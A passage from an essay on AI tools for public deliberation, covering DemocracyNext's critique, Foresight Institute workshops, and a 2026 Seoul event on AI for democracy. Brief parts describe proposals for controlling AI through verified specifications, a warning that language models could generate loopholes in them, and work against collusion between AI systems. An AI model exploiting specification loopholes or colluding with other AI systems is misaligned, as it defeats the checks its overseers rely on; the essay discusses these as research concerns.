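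DemocracyNext's second paper, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), covers how AI affects the people taking part. It argues that assemblies are valuable partly because they exercise seven abilities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It also borrows a test from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, who calls a tool complementary if people keep the underlying ability without the tool, as they do with an abacus, and competitive if the ability declines.

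By this test, having a model summarise a group's transcripts and presenting the summary to the group as "what you said" is competitive. Facilitators told DemocracyNext that sorting ideas into themes is central to the process, and that groups lose energy when a machine does it. The paper is even more critical of AI agents that stand in for people, because the people themselves then listen to no one and learn nothing. The same objection applies to the early Talk to the City chatbots if organisers use them in place of a conversation. Another problem with a chatbot is that, unlike a list of quotations, it can answer a question that none of the people it represents ever considered.

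There is fairly little evidence for this loss of ability. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few of these tools have been tested empirically and that they are reasoning about likely effects. They cite a 2026 study in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading led to worse performance once the help stopped, but the study did not involve group discussions. The objection is also weaker when nobody would read the comments at all without an AI summary, which is usually the case with 10,000 comments.

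They do accept summaries as a starting point. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a forty-person citizens' assembly worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had checked. The group could use it as a common basis for further discussion.

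## How the idea was received, and the alternatives offered at the workshop

The only direct sign of how people at the 2023 workshop received McKenzie's idea is that one of the seven working groups discussed Talk to the City on the second day. The group's project was "marginal governance improvement", or getting better decisions from institutions with very little effort. According to Foresight Institute's *Working Group 2*, the members considered the tool alongside Public Editor, a project in which volunteers mark errors of reasoning in news articles. They thought health care, universities, school boards and Wikipedia could benefit from software that improves discussion and helps people reach decisions.

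School boards and Wikipedia look like the best places to start. A school board makes real decisions and may hear from more parents than it has time for, while Wikipedia's editors are already supposed to settle disputes by weighing reasons instead of counting votes. The group was warier of using AI in politics, though Foresight doesn't record why. The group also discussed training AI models on large numbers of opinions, which could involve very little deliberation if the model predicts what people would say and nobody asks them.

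It's hard to know how independent this interest was, because Foresight doesn't name the group's members. McKenzie attended the workshop, as did Nicholas Brigham Adams of Goodly Labs, the non-profit behind Public Editor. The group may have been discussing its own members' tools.

Argument mapping, personal AI assistants that protect privacy, and preventing collusion between AI systems won the attendees' vote. Duettmann and colleagues list the governance project among the four that did not win, and give no vote counts.

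Attendees voted on projects, not talks, and the projects were at very different stages. The argument-mapping team had a proof of concept and staff ready to start, while the governance group was still asking people to suggest uses. The winning team also wanted to generate "deliberation and argument maps", so attendees voted for something close to McKenzie's subject.

Funding may have mattered more than the vote. Foresight previewed a new AI safety grant at the workshop and encouraged the groups to apply, but it covered neurotechnology, security and interactions between multiple AI systems, and a discussion tool for school boards doesn't fit any of those areas well. A project on defining the boundaries between people or systems also lost the vote, yet by May 2024 Foresight was funding Christopher Lakin, a 2023 attendee, to run a workshop on that subject. None of the security and multi-agent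 grantees Foresight listed at the time worked on public deliberation.

No published reply to McKenzie's talk has turned up. Foresight's pages for the recording have no comments, though viewers may have left some on YouTube, where Foresight hosts the video.

### Joyce: mapping the arguments

Jamie Joyce, who worked on the winning argument maps, also gave a talk. Joyce founded the Society Library, a non-profit that extracts arguments, claims and evidence from the media. According to Foresight Institute's *Working Group 7*, the library aims to build a database of every argument on a social or political issue, from every point of view it can detect.

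The library breaks arguments into premises, so a reader can see what each conclusion depends on. In the invented high street example, a resident might argue that a weekend closure would reroute the Saturday bus, that people would then be unable to get to work, and that the street should therefore stay open. A map would show the bus company's offer to keep running along the street as an objection to the first premise. Talk to the City would show the council that residents are worried about the bus, but not whether the closure would reroute it.

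An argument map also includes a point no matter how many people make it. If one resident out of ten thousand spots a serious flaw in the plan, the objection gets its own place on the map, whereas a summary that puts the most common topics first might bury it. People can reuse a map, and Joyce suggested that maps of the debates in AI safety could help new researchers learn the field faster.

Joyce wants to find out what the arguments are, whoever made them, rather than what the members of a group need, as McKenzie does. A map won't show the council how many people rely on the bus or how much it matters to them. It also leaves out people whose views never reached the media, such as the woman in Michigan whose story about repairing an abandoned house was not a position in a published debate.

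The maps didn't settle what was true either, at least in 2023. Joyce and the two other presenters, Brendon Wong of Cosmic and Rob Luke of AE Studio, said they gathered information and context before judging how likely a claim was to be true, and their maps didn't include probabilities. Joyce also found it hard to extract chains of reasoning from ordinary language and to link related premises. This is probably less of an obstacle now because language models have improved so much since then.

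### Miller: trading without agreeing

Mark S. Miller, the computer scientist from Agoric, offered a more radical alternative, which was to let people cooperate without agreeing on what they want. He drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets coordinate what millions of people know without anyone having to collect it. A baker and a customer only need to agree on the price of a loaf. They don't need to produce a group ranking, so they can't get stuck in a majority cycle, and they can trade without first listening to ten thousand other people.

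This is a very good answer to the problem of scale, since billions of people already trade with strangers, but it needs rules that nobody can secretly break. Miller's main technical proposal is object capabilities, a security method in which a program can use only the particular things it has been given permission to use. For example, a shopping program with permission to spend ten dollars couldn't access the rest of the account.

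Miller applies similar thinking to politics. He draws on James Madison, who wanted to divide power so that ambitious people would keep each other in check, and contrasts this with plans in which a single AI or its owner takes over. In 2024 his Agoric colleague Dean Tribble made a related argument that smart contracts, agreements that software enforces, let strangers cooperate safely and could do the same for AI systems.

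But the high street can't be both open and closed to cars on a Saturday, so residents can't each buy their own version. Shops that want a closure could offer to pay for extra buses, which might help, but such bargaining favours whoever has the most money. People must also first choose the market's rules as a group. Miller himself listed informed consent among the remaining challenges. People can't really consent to terms they don't understand, so even voluntary exchange needs some of the explaining that McKenzie wanted.

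### Miyazono: telling an AI what counts as success

Evan Miyazono, then at Protocol Labs, presented the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for controlling AI systems. In it, people talk to a language model that helps them turn what they want into a specification, a precise statement of the outcomes they would accept. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to produce behaviour that people can control.

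By the May 2024 workshop, Miyazono was at Atlas Computing and spoke more about checking the results. Users, engineers and regulators would specify the properties they want without having to work out how to achieve them. Software would then generate a proof that a proposed solution has those properties. His near-term examples were programs that don't crash and designed molecules that don't interfere with particular parts of a cell.

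A specification is attractive because it can be enforced. A council can ignore a report from Talk to the City, but if engineers properly build a system to require a check before acting, it can't act until it passes. If an AI planned the town's bus timetable, residents could require a Saturday stop within 300 metres of the old one.

They would find it much harder to specify that the street should still feel like theirs, and much of what McKenzie hoped to uncover is similarly hard to specify. The method also doesn't settle what to do when people want incompatible outcomes. They still have to vote, bargain or talk before anyone can write a single specification, so Miyazono's approach could more easily follow a deliberation than replace one. Miyazono also warned that language models could generate loopholes, which is a reason to have many people examine the wording.

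### Deliberation at Foresight events in 2024

Miyazono worked directly on deliberation at the February 2024 hackathon, which Foresight ran with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He joined the seven-person team behind the Global Deliberation Coordinator, which also included Aviv Ovadya of newDemocracy and Joshua Tan of Metagov. *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024) lists all seven members, and McKenzie isn't one of them. The project tied for second place and received $5,000.

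The team proposed "Global Deliberation as a Service". An international organisation, government or company with a difficult question could ask the coordinator to bring together a representative sample of the world's population and give them the support needed for a good discussion. This is almost the reverse of Talk to the City, since a fairly small group would talk on everyone else's behalf.

The team also wanted organisations to commit in advance to using the service, to attract investment. These commitments could help with a weakness of the documented Talk to the City projects in Michigan and Taiwan, which are not known to have led to any decisions. An organisation that has promised to use a deliberation has more reason to act on it, though the promise alone wouldn't oblige it to accept the result.

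McKenzie, whom Erkers lists as the AI Objectives Institute's director of strategy, was on the Scenario Planning Institution team, which shared second place. The team planned to model futures with transformative AI that companies, large countries and armed forces might overlook, and to encourage public discussion of them. *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, May 2024) reported that all three prize-winning projects were being turned into real institutions. By then Duettmann and Erkers were calling the third one the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, and it focused on war games and role-play.

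The AI Objectives Institute's contribution to the May workshop was on the same subject. Portia Murray, whom the event page calls Portia Fox, spoke about using war games to anticipate harm from AI. McKenzie joined a working group on systemic risk, which proposed "risk observatories" to watch for early signs of trouble such as job losses or a collapse of trust caused by deepfakes. In the record of Foresight's 2024 events, her contributions are mainly about forecasting and risk.

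Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project gave the talk closest to McKenzie's at that workshop. The project runs experiments in giving people more say over technology. Siddarth argued that people should control decisions that affect them and that spreading power is often the best way to secure that control, although good decentralised decisions are hard to make. The project had worked with OpenAI on evaluating AI systems, with a Taiwanese ministry on regulating AI in elections, and with Anthropic on retraining the Claude model on a constitution written by a thousand randomly selected people.

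The Anthropic experiment went further than the Michigan and Taiwan projects because the public's contribution changed a product. Siddarth had also learned that such methods are useful when they bring out information that isn't already available. That fits the Michigan interviews well, and it suggests that asking thousands of people to repeat familiar arguments would achieve little. Siddarth wanted more experiments with real people and institutions to establish when collective intelligence leads to better decisions. In Foresight's summary, Siddarth does not mention McKenzie or Talk to the City.

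### Seoul, July 2026

Foresight returned to the subject on 5 July 2026 with a one-day workshop in Seoul on AI for democracy, run with the Cooperative AI Foundation alongside ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The event page, Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation*, lists neither McKenzie nor the AI Objectives Institute among the speakers and contributors. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it, so most of the published conclusions are unattributed.

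Takahiro Anno, the Tokyo candidate who used Talk to the City, is a link between the event and McKenzie's institute. He founded a political party called Team Mirai in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), an account of the workshop's takeaways, describes how the party now works. A citizen tells a chatbot about a problem, and the AI asks follow-up questions and drafts a policy. If enough people support it, the party's lawmakers may submit it to the national legislature. The party won eleven seats in Japan's lower house in February 2026, with almost 7 per cent of the vote. *Supercooperation* doesn't mention Talk to the City, and Anno's use of it isn't evidence that McKenzie's talk influenced the party.

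Team Mirai also doesn't have to contact people again to check their claims. Each citizen checks the AI's summary while still there, and the party receives it only if the citizen confirms that it is right.

Another project discussed in Seoul had used an AI moderator to interview 81,000 people around the world. Participants thought AI moderators could draw out nuanced answers from large numbers of people, which fits Turan and McKenzie's hopes for a more conversational bot. Some participants cautioned that such a moderator has a lot of power, because it chooses what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers.

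One conclusion of the workshop was that AI may do more for citizens' assemblies by helping members reflect and listen than by adding participants. This is close to the position of DemocracyNext, whose Sammy McKinney spoke at the workshop. A citizens' assembly in Seoul had tried some of both. Fifty randomly chosen residents of one district discussed climate policy, while other citizens sent in opinions online and AI summarised them for the fifty.

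Participants also doubted that better tools could resolve conflicts between people who want opposite things. Team Mirai avoids such conflicts by taking no position on divisive issues, putting them to a direct vote and acting only if there is consensus. Many of its bills are uncontroversial, such as one extending HPV vaccination to men. This is a sensible way for a small party to build trust, but it leaves the hardest disagreements unresolved.

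The day ended with a Polis poll of 33 statements, in which 57 people took part. They agreed most widely that most current AI cooperation tools will fail under real political incentives. Many of those present build or study such tools, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem, but a poll of 57 invited people is still only informed opinion. Participants most strongly rejected the statement that people don't know what they want and so will be better off leaving decisions to AI agents by 2036.

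David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto gave one reason for the pessimism about incentives. He argued that as AI gets better at running companies, markets and governments, competition will push these institutions to remove people from decisions, and a government that answers to its citizens will fall behind one that puts growth first. He thought the answer was to align civilisation itself, which is very close to what the AI Objectives Institute means by institutional alignment. He put the chance of things going well at about one in five.
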